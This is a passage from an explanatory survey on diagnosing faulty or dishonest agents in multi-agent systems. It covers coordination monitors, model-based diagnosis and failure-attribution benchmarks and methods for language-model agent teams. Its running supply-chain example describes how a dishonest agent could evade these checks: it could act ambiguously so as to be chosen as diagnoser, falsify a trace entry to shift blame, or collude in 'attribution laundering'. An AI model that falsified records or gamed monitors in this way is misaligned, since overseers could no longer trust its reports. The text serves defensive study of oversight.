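Dellarocas and Klein also consider a fraudulent agent that claims every skill, promises to finish any task almost instantly, wins most of the auctions and returns wrong results or none. They propose comparing what each agent delivers over time with the cost, quality and speed in its contracts, but they did not test this in these simulations. The evidence comes from the suspect's clients, so the method requires them to be honest. It also requires an authority that certifies identities, because otherwise an agent with a bad record could come back under a new name, and it cannot catch a first offence.

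Contracts allow a more exact check. *Collaborative Diagnosis of Exceptions to Contracts* (Kafalı, Toni and Torroni, 2011) expresses each contract as commitments that one agent owes another. In its example, a bookstore commits to a customer that a book will arrive if the customer pays. The customer can tell that the bookstore has broken this commitment from two facts it already knows, that it has paid and that the book has not arrived.

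The customer starts a dialogue by asking the bookstore why the book has not arrived. The bookstore can *justify*, by giving a reason why the book is missing, or *rebut*, by giving a reason to think that it has arrived. Before answering, it may ask its deliverer the same question. In the example, the deliverer checks its surroundings, where it might find a signed delivery sheet, and answers that the book has arrived. The bookstore passes this on to the customer as a rebuttal.

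The customer still has no book, although every agent has followed the dialogue rules, and the only evidence of delivery is the deliverer's account of what it saw. Kafalı and colleagues base the agents' reasoning on assumption-based argumentation, a logic in which an agent may assume something as long as nothing it knows contradicts the assumption. This prevents an agent from treating one commitment as both kept and broken, but it doesn't help the customer decide whether to believe the deliverer. The paper also only sketches the proposal, leaving the full definition and any treatment of deadlines for later work.

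A's order has the same problem one link further along the chain. B owes A 100 units, so A can tell from its own count that B broke its commitment, whoever lost the goods, and can claim against B without asking anyone. B then has to find out whether C broke its commitment to hand over 100 units or D broke its commitment to deliver everything it collected. That depends on how many units changed hands at the gate, and when B asks, C says 100 and D says 60.

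| Check | Where the evidence comes from | What a dishonest agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether an agent is alive | The suspect's reply | Reply and do no work |
| Missed deadline | The client's own clock | Blame a lost message |
| Record of cost, quality and speed | Earlier clients | Behave well until a valuable order comes along |
| Broken commitment | What the creditor itself received | Shift the blame to the next agent in the chain |
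| Request for an explanation | The suspect's account | Invent one |

### Inferring a plan from behaviour

Social diagnosis reduces the need to rely on agents' reports by inferring what an agent believes from what it does. In Kaminka and Tambe's 1998 experiments, for example, three simulated helicopters were to fly to a landmark, where two attackers would land and wait while a scout flew on to look for the enemy. In one run, an attacker's sensor missed the landmark, and the attacker flew on beside the scout. It had seen the other attacker land but drew no conclusion from that.

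Kaminka and Tambe added a monitor to detect coordination failures. It uses a library of plans that all the pilots share, each with conditions for starting and stopping. The monitor watches a teammate and looks for the plans that fit its actions. Some plans belong to the whole team, and every pilot should be following the same one at the same time, so a difference means that coordination has failed.

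The monitor then works backwards through the conditions. The other attacker has stopped flying in formation, so it must believe that it has met the enemy or reached the landmark. It has started waiting, which requires it to have reached the landmark. Only the belief that the landmark is below explains both changes. The failing attacker adopts this belief, and its own plan now requires it to land.

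The 1998 tests covered every combination of pilots missing the landmark, first with the monitor on an attacker and then with it on the scout. At least one pilot failed in 14 of these cases. The monitor detected 11 of the failures and correctly explained nine. In two of the three it overlooked, all three pilots missed the landmark and so continued to agree. In the other, both attackers missed it, and the attacker with the monitor could not tell that the scout had seen it, because the scout flies forward either way. Pilots that checked only their own sensors would have detected none of the 14.

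A team can also agree and still make no progress. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2000) describes a scout that never finds the enemy while its two teammates wait indefinitely for its signal. The three pilots do not disagree, so the monitor reports nothing. Similarly, if C, D and E all said that 60 units had changed hands, comparing their statements would reveal nothing, and A would have to compare the figure with the contract.

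### Missed failures and false alarms

When a teammate's behaviour fits several plans, the monitor has to choose one. In the later study, Kaminka and Tambe worked out what each way of choosing guarantees.

One rule is to assume as much agreement as the behaviour allows. For each assignment of plans to agents that fits their behaviour, the monitor divides the number of agents by the number of different plans, then picks an assignment with the highest ratio. Three pilots on one plan score 3, and three pilots on three plans score 1. This rule never raises a false alarm, because if the pilots really are on the same plan, the assignment that puts them all on it is among the candidates and has the highest possible score. The monitor therefore picks that assignment or another in which everyone agrees.

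The opposite rule, which assumes as much disagreement as possible, never misses a disagreement but raises false alarms. The pilots disagreed in six of eight variations of the landmark scene with an attacker as monitor. The rule that favours agreement detected four of the six disagreements and raised no false alarms. The rule that favours disagreement detected all six, but also raised false alarms in both cases where the pilots agreed.

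No fixed rule based only on the degree of agreement can avoid both errors. If a teammate would act the same way under two plans, the monitor sees the same behaviour whether or not the teammate shares its plan, so it gives the same answer in both situations and is wrong in one. The monitor can ask fewer questions by applying both rules and asking only when their answers differ, which happened in four of the eight cases.

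A better solution is to have more pilots watching. When the scout was the monitor, it caught all six disagreements, because it knew its own plan and the attackers' behaviour did not fit that plan. An agent is a key agent for two plans if it visibly behaves differently under each. Kaminka and Tambe proved more generally that if every pair of team plans has a key agent, and all the members use the rule that favours agreement and watch the key agents, at least one member notices each disagreement and nobody raises a false alarm.

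The proof assumes that the observer's library includes whatever plan each teammate is really following. That is reasonable for pilots from one developer but doubtful for D. A may know the honest plans for moving goods from C's gate to its own dock, but its library has no plan for selling forty units on the side. The scout's behaviour was ambiguous by accident, but D can make its behaviour ambiguous on purpose by keeping to the usual route and timetable while it sells the units. Everything A can see then fits an honest delivery, so A clears D under the rule that favours agreement.

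Explaining a disagreement takes more accurate information than detecting it. In another test, the scout found the enemy and called the two attackers, but neither heard the message. The scout saw them sitting still and correctly concluded that they were not following its plan, but wrongly guessed that headquarters had ordered them to halt. In these experiments, the diagnosis failed whenever the monitor was wrong about which plan a teammate was following.

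### Asking who disagrees about what

In their 2007 study, Kalech and Kaminka define the diagnosis of a disagreement as a list of contradictory beliefs and the agents that hold them. They compare two ways of producing this list. In reporting, every agent sends the diagnoser the beliefs behind its current behaviour. In querying, the diagnoser first infers from each agent's behaviour what that agent might believe, then asks about what remains uncertain.

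The diagnoser chooses its questions like a good player of twenty questions, by asking about the belief that divides the remaining possibilities most evenly. The measure is entropy:

−Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of possibilities in which the belief is true, false or irrelevant. Suppose there are four possibilities. A belief that is true in two of them and irrelevant in the other two scores 1, and one that is true in three and irrelevant in the fourth scores about 0.81. The diagnoser asks about the first belief, because either answer eliminates half of the possibilities.

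The study also varied who did the diagnosing: every agent, whichever agents noticed the failure, one agent chosen in advance, or the agent that would need to ask the fewest questions. Kalech and Kaminka tested six combinations, each on 33,000 disagreements in teams of two to 36 simulated pilots. In one case, eight of twenty pilots believed they had reached a landmark and the other twelve did not.

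| Who diagnoses | Method | Messages about beliefs | Longest computing time for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent | Reporting | 912 | 2 ms |
| Those that noticed the failure | Querying | 608 | 23 ms |
| One chosen in advance | Reporting | 46 | 2 ms |
| One chosen in advance | Querying | 31 | 25 ms |
| The one with fewest questions to ask | Querying | 30 | 25 ms |
| The one with fewest questions to ask | Reporting | 46 | 21 ms |

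Using a single diagnoser saved most of the messages. Inferring other agents' beliefs saved some more but took longer, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of beliefs. The agents also sent 380 messages to alert one another to the failure in every method except the one where the agents that noticed the failure diagnosed it. Kalech and Kaminka leave these alerts out of their averages, so the totals differ less than the table suggests.

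With only five companies, A can use any of these methods, but it cannot rely on their assumption that agents answer truthfully. Kalech and Kaminka treat a reported belief as certain, which makes the diagnosis correct by construction. Applied to A's order, reporting would yield the finding that C and E believe 100 units changed hands and D believes 60. A already has these figures as claims, and the method would add only the assumption that the companies believe what they claim.

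Querying restricts a lying agent a little more, because an answer that contradicts its visible behaviour would expose the lie. But the diagnoser asks only about what that behaviour leaves open, so a false answer would not contradict anything observed. Minimising the number of questions also removes redundant ones that might have exposed an inconsistency.

Choosing the agent that needs to ask the fewest questions as the diagnoser is riskier still. An agent does not have to question itself, so the job tends to go to the one whose behaviour is hardest to interpret. In one of Kalech and Kaminka's examples, the scout becomes the diagnoser because its flight fits two plans, whereas the attackers have landed, which shows what they believe. This is efficient in a team of honest pilots, but in an open system the agent that the others understand least would run the investigation, and a dishonest agent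 could act ambiguously to be chosen.

### Finding a minimal set of faulty agents

A diagnoser can manage without a shared library of plans if it knows which actions should go together. Kalech and Kaminka (2005), in *Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures*, use two kinds of rule. For an action *x* by one agent and an action *y* by another, the rules are:

- Act together: (*x* ∧ *y*) ∨ (¬*x* ∧ ¬*y*), meaning that both actions happen or neither does.
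- Must not act together: ¬(*x* ∧ *y*), meaning that at most one of them happens.

In the model, two agents that are both working normally keep every rule that links them. If a rule is broken, at least one of the two agents is faulty, and Kalech and Kaminka call them a conflict pair. A diagnosis is a minimal set of agents that includes at least one member of every conflict pair. Minimal means that removing any agent would leave some conflict pair with no member in the set.

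A's order can serve as a small example, with "reports 100" and "reports 60" as the actions and a rule that C, D and E must report the same figure for the same handover. C and E agree, so the conflict pairs are C–D and D–E. If D is faulty, that explains both conflicts. If D is sound, C and E must both be faulty. The minimal diagnoses are therefore {D} and {C, E}, the same two explanations that A had before it collected any records. C and D could also both be faulty, but the search leaves out {C, D} because it contains {D}. Minimality is a preference for accusing as few agents as possible, and it doesn't rule out larger sets.

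A larger case from the 2005 paper shows that the smallest set may not be enough. Six agents each have two possible actions, and all six have chosen action 1. This breaks five of the eight rules between them, and the conflict pairs are A1–A2, A1–A4, A1–A6, A2–A3 and A2–A5. The minimal diagnoses are:

- {A1, A2}
- {A1, A3, A5}
- {A2, A4, A6}

Correcting only A1 and A2 cannot restore coordination, although this pair has fewer agents than either of the three-member sets. One of the rules requires A1 to take action 2 exactly when A2 takes action 1, and the two agents still break it if they both switch to action 2. Switching all the agents in either three-member set does restore coordination.

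Kalech and Kaminka therefore also define a stricter kind of diagnosis, which requires that some change to the accused agents' actions would satisfy every rule. In his thesis, Kalech explains more generally that a consistency-based diagnosis only has to avoid contradicting the observations, while an abductive one has to account for them. The stricter test doesn't help with A's order, because the figures would match if D had reported 100 or if C and E had both reported 60.

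### Why the search is hard

If we draw each agent as a point and each conflict pair as a line between two points, a diagnosis is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line, called a vertex cover. Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that have no known fast method. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of agents.

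Diagnosis is at least as hard as finding a smallest vertex cover, because any graph can arise from a team. Each point is an agent with two actions, and two agents joined by a line are forbidden from both taking action 1. If all the agents take action 1, every line is a conflict pair. A diagnoser that could always find the smallest set of faulty agents quickly could therefore find the smallest vertex cover of any graph quickly.

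Listing every minimal diagnosis can be slow simply because there may be so many. If forty agents form twenty separate conflict pairs, each minimal diagnosis accuses one agent from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ of them, or just over a million. Kalech and Kaminka's basic method checks sets of one agent, then sets of two, and so on, skipping any set that contains a diagnosis it has already found. In the worst case this takes time proportional to 2ⁿ for *n* agents. The stricter kind of diagnosis is NP-hard too, because the diagnoser must search for combinations of actions that satisfy all the rules.

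None of this matters for A's order, because C, D and E have only eight subsets. But in a market with hundreds of agents, a diagnoser might have to settle for a few plausible diagnoses and could miss the true one.

Two other features of the method matter more to A. After finding the suspects, Kalech and Kaminka use a description of how each agent's sensors determine its actions to trace the suspect's action back to the sensor that must have misled it. Nobody outside D's company has that description for D, so A can trace a fault only as far as the agent. The 2005 model also counts a message lost in transit as a fault in the agent that should have received it. This keeps the mathematics simple, but if C's dispatch note went missing, A would blame D for the network's failure.

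### When one agent lies or the majority is wrong

Social diagnosis does not always side with the majority. In one of the 1998 tests, both attackers missed the landmark, but the scout, which was running the monitor, had seen it. The scout detected and explained the failure even though the attackers agreed with each other. A majority vote would have overruled it. Imitating a teammate would also have failed, because an attacker that copies the other attacker also copies its mistakes, and the scout has no teammate in its own role to copy.

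When the monitor decides how to recover, it assumes that a sensor may miss a landmark but will never report one that isn't there, so one pilot that has seen the landmark overrides any number that have not. A single dishonest attacker could exploit this by landing early on purpose. A pilot that had not seen the landmark would then wrongly infer that it was below, and land too. Comparing pilots only with trusted teammates prevents this, but A has no trusted teammates. The counts at C's gate can also be wrong in either direction, so there is no type of report that A should always believe.

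The preference for small sets can mislead in the opposite way, by favouring a majority whose reports are not independent. Suppose C's gate camera has its own agent, which also takes the figure 100 from C's packing list. This agent conflicts with D too, so the minimal diagnoses become {D} and {C, E, camera}, and clearing D now means accusing three agents instead of two. The copied figure adds no evidence, yet a dishonest C could keep making D look worse by adding agents that read the same list.

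Each conflict pair contains at least one faulty agent, however many agents lie or copy, provided that both statements concern the same event and reached A unaltered. Pairs that share no member must contain different faulty agents, which gives A a minimum number of faulty agents. In the six-agent case, A1–A4 and A2–A3 share no member, so at least two agents are faulty. C–D and D–E share D, so A can be sure of only one faulty agent.

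## Finding the faulty agent in execution traces

Comparing the statements of C, D and E leaves A with two explanations: either D alone is at fault, or C and E both are. Execution traces, the time-ordered records of messages, actions and tool results, give A two more ways to choose between them. A can look across many orders for an agent that often appears in the failed ones, or read the failed order's trace for the step where things went wrong. Both methods assume the traces are accurate, so D can change the result by changing what the traces contain.

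### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Programmers have long found bugs by comparing test runs. In spectrum-based fault localisation, they run a program many times, note which parts of the code each run used and whether it failed, and rank the parts by how closely their use coincides with failure. They don't need to know how any part works, so the technique also suits black-box agents. One common formula, the Ochiai score, is:

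*failed runs the agent took part in* / √(*all failed runs* × *all runs the agent took part in*)

Suppose A has placed ten orders and four arrived short. C supplied all ten. D carried five, including the four short ones.

| Agent | Failed runs | Successful runs | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 1 | 4 / √(4 × 5) = 0.89 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 4 / √(4 × 10) = 0.63 |
| D, with its part in two failures hidden | 2 | 1 | 2 / √(4 × 3) = 0.58 |

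The score is the geometric mean of the share of all failures that involved the agent and the share of the agent's runs that failed. These shares are 100% and 80% for D, and 100% and 40% for C. A learns nothing about C from C's score, because C took part in every run and A has no runs without C to compare. Any agent that takes part in every run scores the square root of the overall failure rate, here √0.4.

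This makes it easy to blame C wrongly. If D carries two of the short loads under two other names, its own score falls to 0.58, each new name scores 0.50, and C ranks first despite having done nothing wrong. But if D hides only one failure, it still scores 0.75, and if it uses the same false name twice, that name scores 0.71 and A will investigate it. A can prevent the trick by recording the truck and driver at its own dock instead of relying on the carrier named in the trace.

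Even with accurate records, the score measures only association. If the failures had nothing to do with D, the chance of all four falling among its five orders would be 1 in 42, low enough to justify a closer look at D. But if E inspected exactly the loads that D carried, E would also score 0.89, and more orders with the same pairing would not show which one was at fault. Or D may drive only the longest routes, where goods go missing regardless of the driver.

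### Rerunning a task to get a comparison

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, applied this technique to language-model agents. In their main example, a team of agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. An agent ran a badly worded web search at step 3 and a similar one at step 21, so the team never found the volume. A language model that read the log instead identified step 11 as the cause, where an agent had failed to open a file and the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found". Across repeated runs, the bad search kept appearing in the failures, while the successful runs used a better one.

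The FAMAS method reruns the failed task 20 times. A language model converts each log into triples of an agent, an action and the resulting state, and groups triples that mean the same thing. FAMAS then scores each triple with the ordinary average of the two shares that the Ochiai score combines. It raises the score of a triple that recurs within the failed run or makes up much of its agent's activity, so that a rarely used agent can still rank high. Repeats of a triple within one run slightly reduce that run's weight, which keeps routine actions such as planning from dominating the ranking.

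FAMAS ranked the right agent first in 57.6% of 184 failed runs and the right step first in 29.4%. The plain Ochiai score achieved 54.4% and 21.7%, so FAMAS's additions to it helped mainly with finding the step. Tarantula, another standard formula, identified the agent in only 2.7% of runs because it cannot rank anything when no rerun succeeds. Five reruns worked almost as well as 20, identifying an average of 46 correct steps instead of 54. Each diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, mostly spent rerunning the task and processing the logs. Someone also had to know the right answer to sort the reruns into successes and failures.

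A can easily tell whether an order arrived complete, but it cannot place the same order 20 times just to study it. D might also deliver honestly while it knows that A is investigating. A can use its past orders as the runs instead. They cost nothing extra and D can't change how it behaved in them, but they differ in season, route and size, and any of these differences might explain the failures.

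### The decisive error in a single run

When A has only one failed run, it can search the trace for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the usual formal version. For each step *i*, let τ*ᵢ* be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step *i* and everything afterwards had adjusted to that. The decisive step is then:

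*i*\* = min { *i* : τ*ᵢ* succeeds }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step *i*\*. If C handed over 100 units and D removed 40, D is responsible. If C packed 60 units and E certified 100 without counting, C is responsible, because C acted before E and packing correctly would have saved the order.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run counts as recoverable until that agent fails to catch it. Under this rule, E made the decisive error in the second case. The same accurate trace therefore identifies C as the faulty agent under one rule and E under the other, so A should settle what E's inspection was for before asking anyone to read the trace.

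Some failures have no decisive error. Suppose C packs only 80 units and D then removes 20. If C had packed correctly, 80 units would have arrived, and if D had delivered everything, 80 would also have arrived. Neither correction alone saves the order, so neither agent's error meets the definition. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures among agents from different providers, describes a deliberate version called attribution laundering, in which colluding agents divide up a harmful act so that no single agent's part is necessary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an innocent version, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm. Better records don't help with such failures, because there is no decisive step to find.

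### From output logs to full traces

Most current work starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Developers built one of the systems by hand, and it supplied 58 runs. An algorithm assembled the other 126 systems, which supplied one run each. Three experts discussed each run until they agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step. In the original tests, language models given the same task reached at best 53.5% accuracy on the agent and 14.2% on the step. Ge and colleagues report 23.7% and 14.4% for random guessing, so these early methods did better than chance at finding the agent but only about as well as chance at finding the step.

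Attributing failures in Who&When was difficult partly because it records only what agents produced, not the instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer cannot reliably attribute the failure from these logs. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. A separate program between the agents and their language model captured every request, response and tool interaction, so the agents did not write the record themselves.

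With full traces and the correct answer to the task, the best method that didn't rerun anything identified the faulty agent in 65.9% of runs and the faulty step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, it identified them in 59.1% and 26.1%. Removing the agents' inputs and the description of the system lowered accuracy more, to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step, even with the correct answer. A's investigator is in this position, since C and D will show their messages but not the prompts and internal instructions behind them. Letting the method rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and barely changed agent accuracy.

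People find the task hard too. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Tracing back from the visible failure

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts at the end of the run. A language model infers from the task description what success would have required and finds the step where the failure became visible. For A's order, that step is the count of 60 at A's dock. The model then divides the log into subtasks and notes which steps produced information that later steps used. Tracing these links back from the dock leads to D's delivery, D's pickup, C's packing and B's order, and leaves out steps that did not affect the delivery.

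Next, the model reads the remaining steps forwards and marks where an error first appears, where agents pass it on or change it, and where someone corrects it. This separates the source of an error from the agents that merely relied on it. Other failures occur when agents keep repeating an action without making progress, so EMFA also searches for these loops and the step that started each one.

Each of the two searches suggests up to two steps. For every suggestion, the model proposes the smallest repair and predicts whether the run would then have succeeded. It doesn't rerun anything, so the prediction can be wrong in the same way as the reading that produced the suggestion. On systems assembled by an algorithm, EMFA found the decisive step in 50.0% of runs. This fell to 33.3% without the search for loops and to 13.5% without the search for spreading errors.

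Suppose D accurately records 100 units at pickup and 60 at delivery in its trace. The shortage first appears while D has the goods, and a repair at that step would have saved the order, so EMFA should identify D. Now suppose D falsely records 60 at pickup as well. On the forward reading, D only passed on a shortage it received, so the earliest error moves to C's packing. The imagined repair supports this, because if C had really packed 60, packing 100 would have saved the order. D has shifted the blame to C by changing one number, even though every stage of the method worked as designed.

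### Checking how agents used what they received

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) points out that a map of which agents relied on which looks the same whether an agent faithfully repeats a false claim or misreads a true one. In the paper's example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ends up in the final answer. The answer depends on both steps, but only the misreading introduced an error.

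BLADE uses Jev, a model that answers multiple-choice questions by giving a probability for each option. For every event in a trace, Jev is asked four questions: which earlier event does this one depend on, repeat, contradict or repair? "None" is always an option. BLADE keeps the links with a probability of at least 0.3 and selects, for each event, at most two earlier events that it probably depends on. Each selected pair is a handoff of information, and Jev chooses among nine labels for how the receiving event used what it got. The labels fall into three groups:

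- Kept: the event used the information faithfully or not at all, or the trace doesn't contain enough evidence to tell.
- Breach: the agent adopted the information without verifying it, applied it where it didn't belong, misread it, or made a new mistake while correcting it.
- Inherited or repaired: the agent passed on an existing error, or corrected one without adding another.

BLADE discards the "kept" labels and any labels on events that are not an agent's decision. Finally, Jev reads the whole trace and the remaining findings, then chooses the decisive step. It can choose a step with no finding against it, because a breach may be harmless, a later agent may have corrected it, or the label may be wrong.

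Guo and colleagues tested which parts of this helped. Compared with simply asking Jev for the decisive step, adding the dependency links alone improved step accuracy on three sets of runs and slightly reduced it on a fourth. Adding the findings about how agents used information raised accuracy by another 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four. Shuffling the links and findings among pairs of events lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 5.1 points, so the benefit came from the content of the findings and not just from a longer prompt. Checking every handoff took at least four times as many checks and was no better on three of the four sets. The study's 1,228 runs cost about $1.90 in total.

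In A's order, this kind of check could help most with E. If the trace shows E receiving C's packing list and then issuing a certificate for 100 units, with no count in between, Jev can flag that E adopted the figure without verifying it. That would weaken the case against D considerably. But if E records a count it never made, the handoff looks sound. D's report of 60 is harder to classify. It contradicts C's dispatch note, so D either misread a correct figure or corrected a wrong one, depending on how many units were on the pallets.

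### The best results of late 2026

The table shows results on the two parts of Who&When. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a third approach, in which one agent turns the trace into a graph and another explores the graph while checking its claims against the log. Only the method with reruns uses the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, assembled systems | Step, assembled systems |
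|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| FAMAS, 20 reruns (Ge and colleagues) | 62.1% | 41.4% | 55.6% | 23.8% |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE (Guo and colleagues) | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs* | not given | not given | not given | 55.2% |

Step accuracy on the assembled systems has roughly tripled since 2025, and *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a still higher 58.7%. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, because the underlying models differ and methods do better when given the correct answer. EMFA scored 50.0% with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but only about 40% with three newer open-weight models. The test sets are also small. On the hand-built system, EMFA beats BLADE in step accuracy by one run out of 58.

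The hand-built system's runs have up to 130 steps, and comparing many runs is still the best way to find the decisive step in them. So if A has a long history of orders, it may learn more from that history than from reading the latest trace closely.

### What a high score measures

Experts label runs slowly, so newer benchmarks create failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injecting an error there and letting the run continue. The benchmark keeps only the runs that then fail, so the injected error marks the decisive step and no expert has to find it (*ReCast*, 2026).

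Manufactured errors can be easier to spot. BLADE found the decisive step in 80.9% of the manufactured failures in *Who&When Pro* that came from Magentic-One, but in only 31.0% of natural failures from the same hand-built system. Length explains part of the gap, since BLADE's accuracy fell to 56.1% on manufactured runs with more than seven agent steps. But a decision that Jev labelled a breach was also less likely to be the decisive step in natural failures, at 11.9% in Who&When compared with 59.5% in the manufactured runs.

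Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether methods could score well on such benchmarks without comparing any steps. ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, stops recording its reasoning after the injected error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error in 310 of 311 runs. A simple classifier that looks at the words of one step at a time found all 311 errors, and 95% of those in a second system where the reasoning continues after the error. GPT-4.1 read each ALFAgent run in full and found 58.8% of the errors. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the classifier recognised side effects of the injection or the faulty steps stated their mistakes plainly.

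Xu and Gao also trained small language models on the ALFAgent labels. These models scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with relevant reasoning. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points. A method trained on manufactured failures may therefore have learned how researchers insert errors, which does not help A.

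Natural failures better show how much careful reading helps. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes natural and injected failures, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that sees one turn at a time each found 82 of 163 errors. On the natural failures alone, GPT-4.1 found 54.5% and the classifier found 20.0%.

The choice of score also matters, especially when several agents may be faulty. In Aegis, another benchmark, the task is to identify every faulty agent. Xu and Gao found that accusing every agent scored 49.2% on a common measure that penalizes both missed culprits and false accusations, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When they counted only exactly correct sets, accusing everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a method in which agents audit themselves and a benchmark of medical and financial agent teams, BLAME, which also counts only exactly correct sets. The stricter measure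 suits A better because A could lose a reliable partner with each false accusation.

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) handles failures with several culprits by checking what went wrong before looking for who did it. A model compares the whole trace with a list of possible errors, such as "an agent deviated from the task requirements", and marks each error as supported, contradicted or uncertain. It looks for the responsible agents only when an error is supported, and it may name more than one. For A's order, the list could include "an agent certified a count it did not make". Unlike methods that must always pick a step, *VerifyMAS* lets the model answer "uncertain" and accuse no one when the trace contains too little evidence.

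### When an agent falsifies its trace

None of the benchmarks described here contains an agent that falsifies its trace. The agents in Who&When failed while trying to do their task. In TraceElephant, a separate program kept the record. In Who&When Pro and BLAME, researchers inserted the errors, and the traces show what followed. The runs do contain false statements. In one ALFAgent run, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed before it has found one. But an earlier step in the same trace shows that the book isn't there, and the agent couldn't delete that step.

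The scores therefore measure only how often a method finds an honest error in an accurate record. A method could find D far less often if D had written its part of the trace to incriminate C. Both EMFA and BLADE depend on contradictions between steps, which a competent liar would remove.

Experiments with damaged records give some idea of what might happen. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, hiding a fifth of the text fields at random lowered accuracy by 8.6 points on average, or by 4.7 with the paper's own method. Random gaps are a mild test because they don't implicate any particular agent. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), a model that had to explain failures from garbled records attributed the failure to the record itself in 79% of cases, compared with 13% when the records were clean. An investigator can at least see this kind of damage, but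 it may also distract from the real error.

Damage that nobody notices is worse. In one agent system tested in *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), corrupting the information about where evidence came from increased false accusations about tenfold. The system still issued as many verdicts, just as decisively, and in some runs a check on whether the verdicts had sufficient grounds gave more reassuring results than before. Only an internal count of sudden alarms revealed the problem. The altered logs in *Hearsay* are closest to D's case, and readers often missed those alterations too.

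Comparing the trace with a second record can expose the faulty event. Magentic-One keeps a ledger of the instructions its lead agent gives. While preparing the *Who&When Pro* data, Guo and colleagues noticed that in 636 of 811 runs, exactly one event differed from its ledger entry, and it was the event with the injected error. They removed the ledger because it revealed the answer to the test. In a real investigation, such a mismatch would be strong evidence, provided the suspected agent could not edit both records.

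Without an independent record, a trace may only narrow the fault down to a conflict pair such as C and D. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) treats failed signature checks the same way. When a receiver rejects a message because its signature check failed, an auditor can't tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying, so it blames the link between them.

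Repeated disputes can then help show which of the two is at fault. If D also disagrees with three other suppliers about their handovers, while C has no disputes with other carriers, suspicion shifts to D. This again compares many runs, but it counts disputes that both sides have acknowledged, so D can't improve its score by leaving its name off a trace. It works only if C and D also deal with other partners, because otherwise every dispute counts equally against both.

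## How much an agent's own report is worth

A can also ask D whether it lost the 40 units. D will probably say no, but so would a carrier that had lost nothing. To decide how much the answer should count, A has to compare how often faulty carriers would say no with how often sound ones would.

### How far a report should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect of any report:

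*odds that D is faulty after the report* = *odds before it* × *P*(report | D is faulty) / *P*(report | D is sound)

The odds are the probability that D is faulty divided by the probability that it is sound. *P*(report | D is faulty) is the probability that D would make this report if it were faulty. The final fraction is the likelihood ratio, and a report can change A's belief only through it. A detailed, confident denial should reassure A more than a curt one only if sound carriers are more likely than faulty ones to give detailed, confident answers.

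Suppose A starts with a 30% suspicion of D, and that 95% of faulty carriers and 99% of sound ones would deny losing the goods (these rates are invented). D's denial lowers the suspicion only to 29%, because faulty carriers are 0.96 times as likely as sound ones to deny the loss. An admission raises it to 68%, because faulty carriers are five times as likely to admit the loss (5% against 1%).

Counting carriers gives the same result. Of 1,000 carriers in D's position, 300 are faulty and 700 are sound. A would hear 978 denials, 285 of them from faulty carriers, and 22 admissions, 15 of them from faulty carriers. An admission is strong evidence but not proof, since seven of the 22 are false. A sound agent might misread the question, or its language model might agree too readily with an accuser. A will also rarely hear an admission, because 285 of the 300 faulty carriers deny everything.

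D's statement that it received 60 units is even weaker evidence than a denial. Since A counted 60 on its own dock, D would say 60 whether or not it lost anything, so the ratio is close to 1. Similarly, C would claim to have handed over 100 whether it packed 100 or 60.

### Why denials carry so little

D loses nothing by denying that it is faulty, and the denial helps D whether or not it is true. If carriers discovered that a phrase such as "we have rechecked our scanners" persuaded customers, faulty carriers would start using it too, and it would soon be no more informative than a plain denial. Reports are more useful when the sender and the receiver want the same thing. A pilot who misleads the rest of the team puts the pilot's own mission at risk, whereas D avoids paying for 40 units if A believes its denial.

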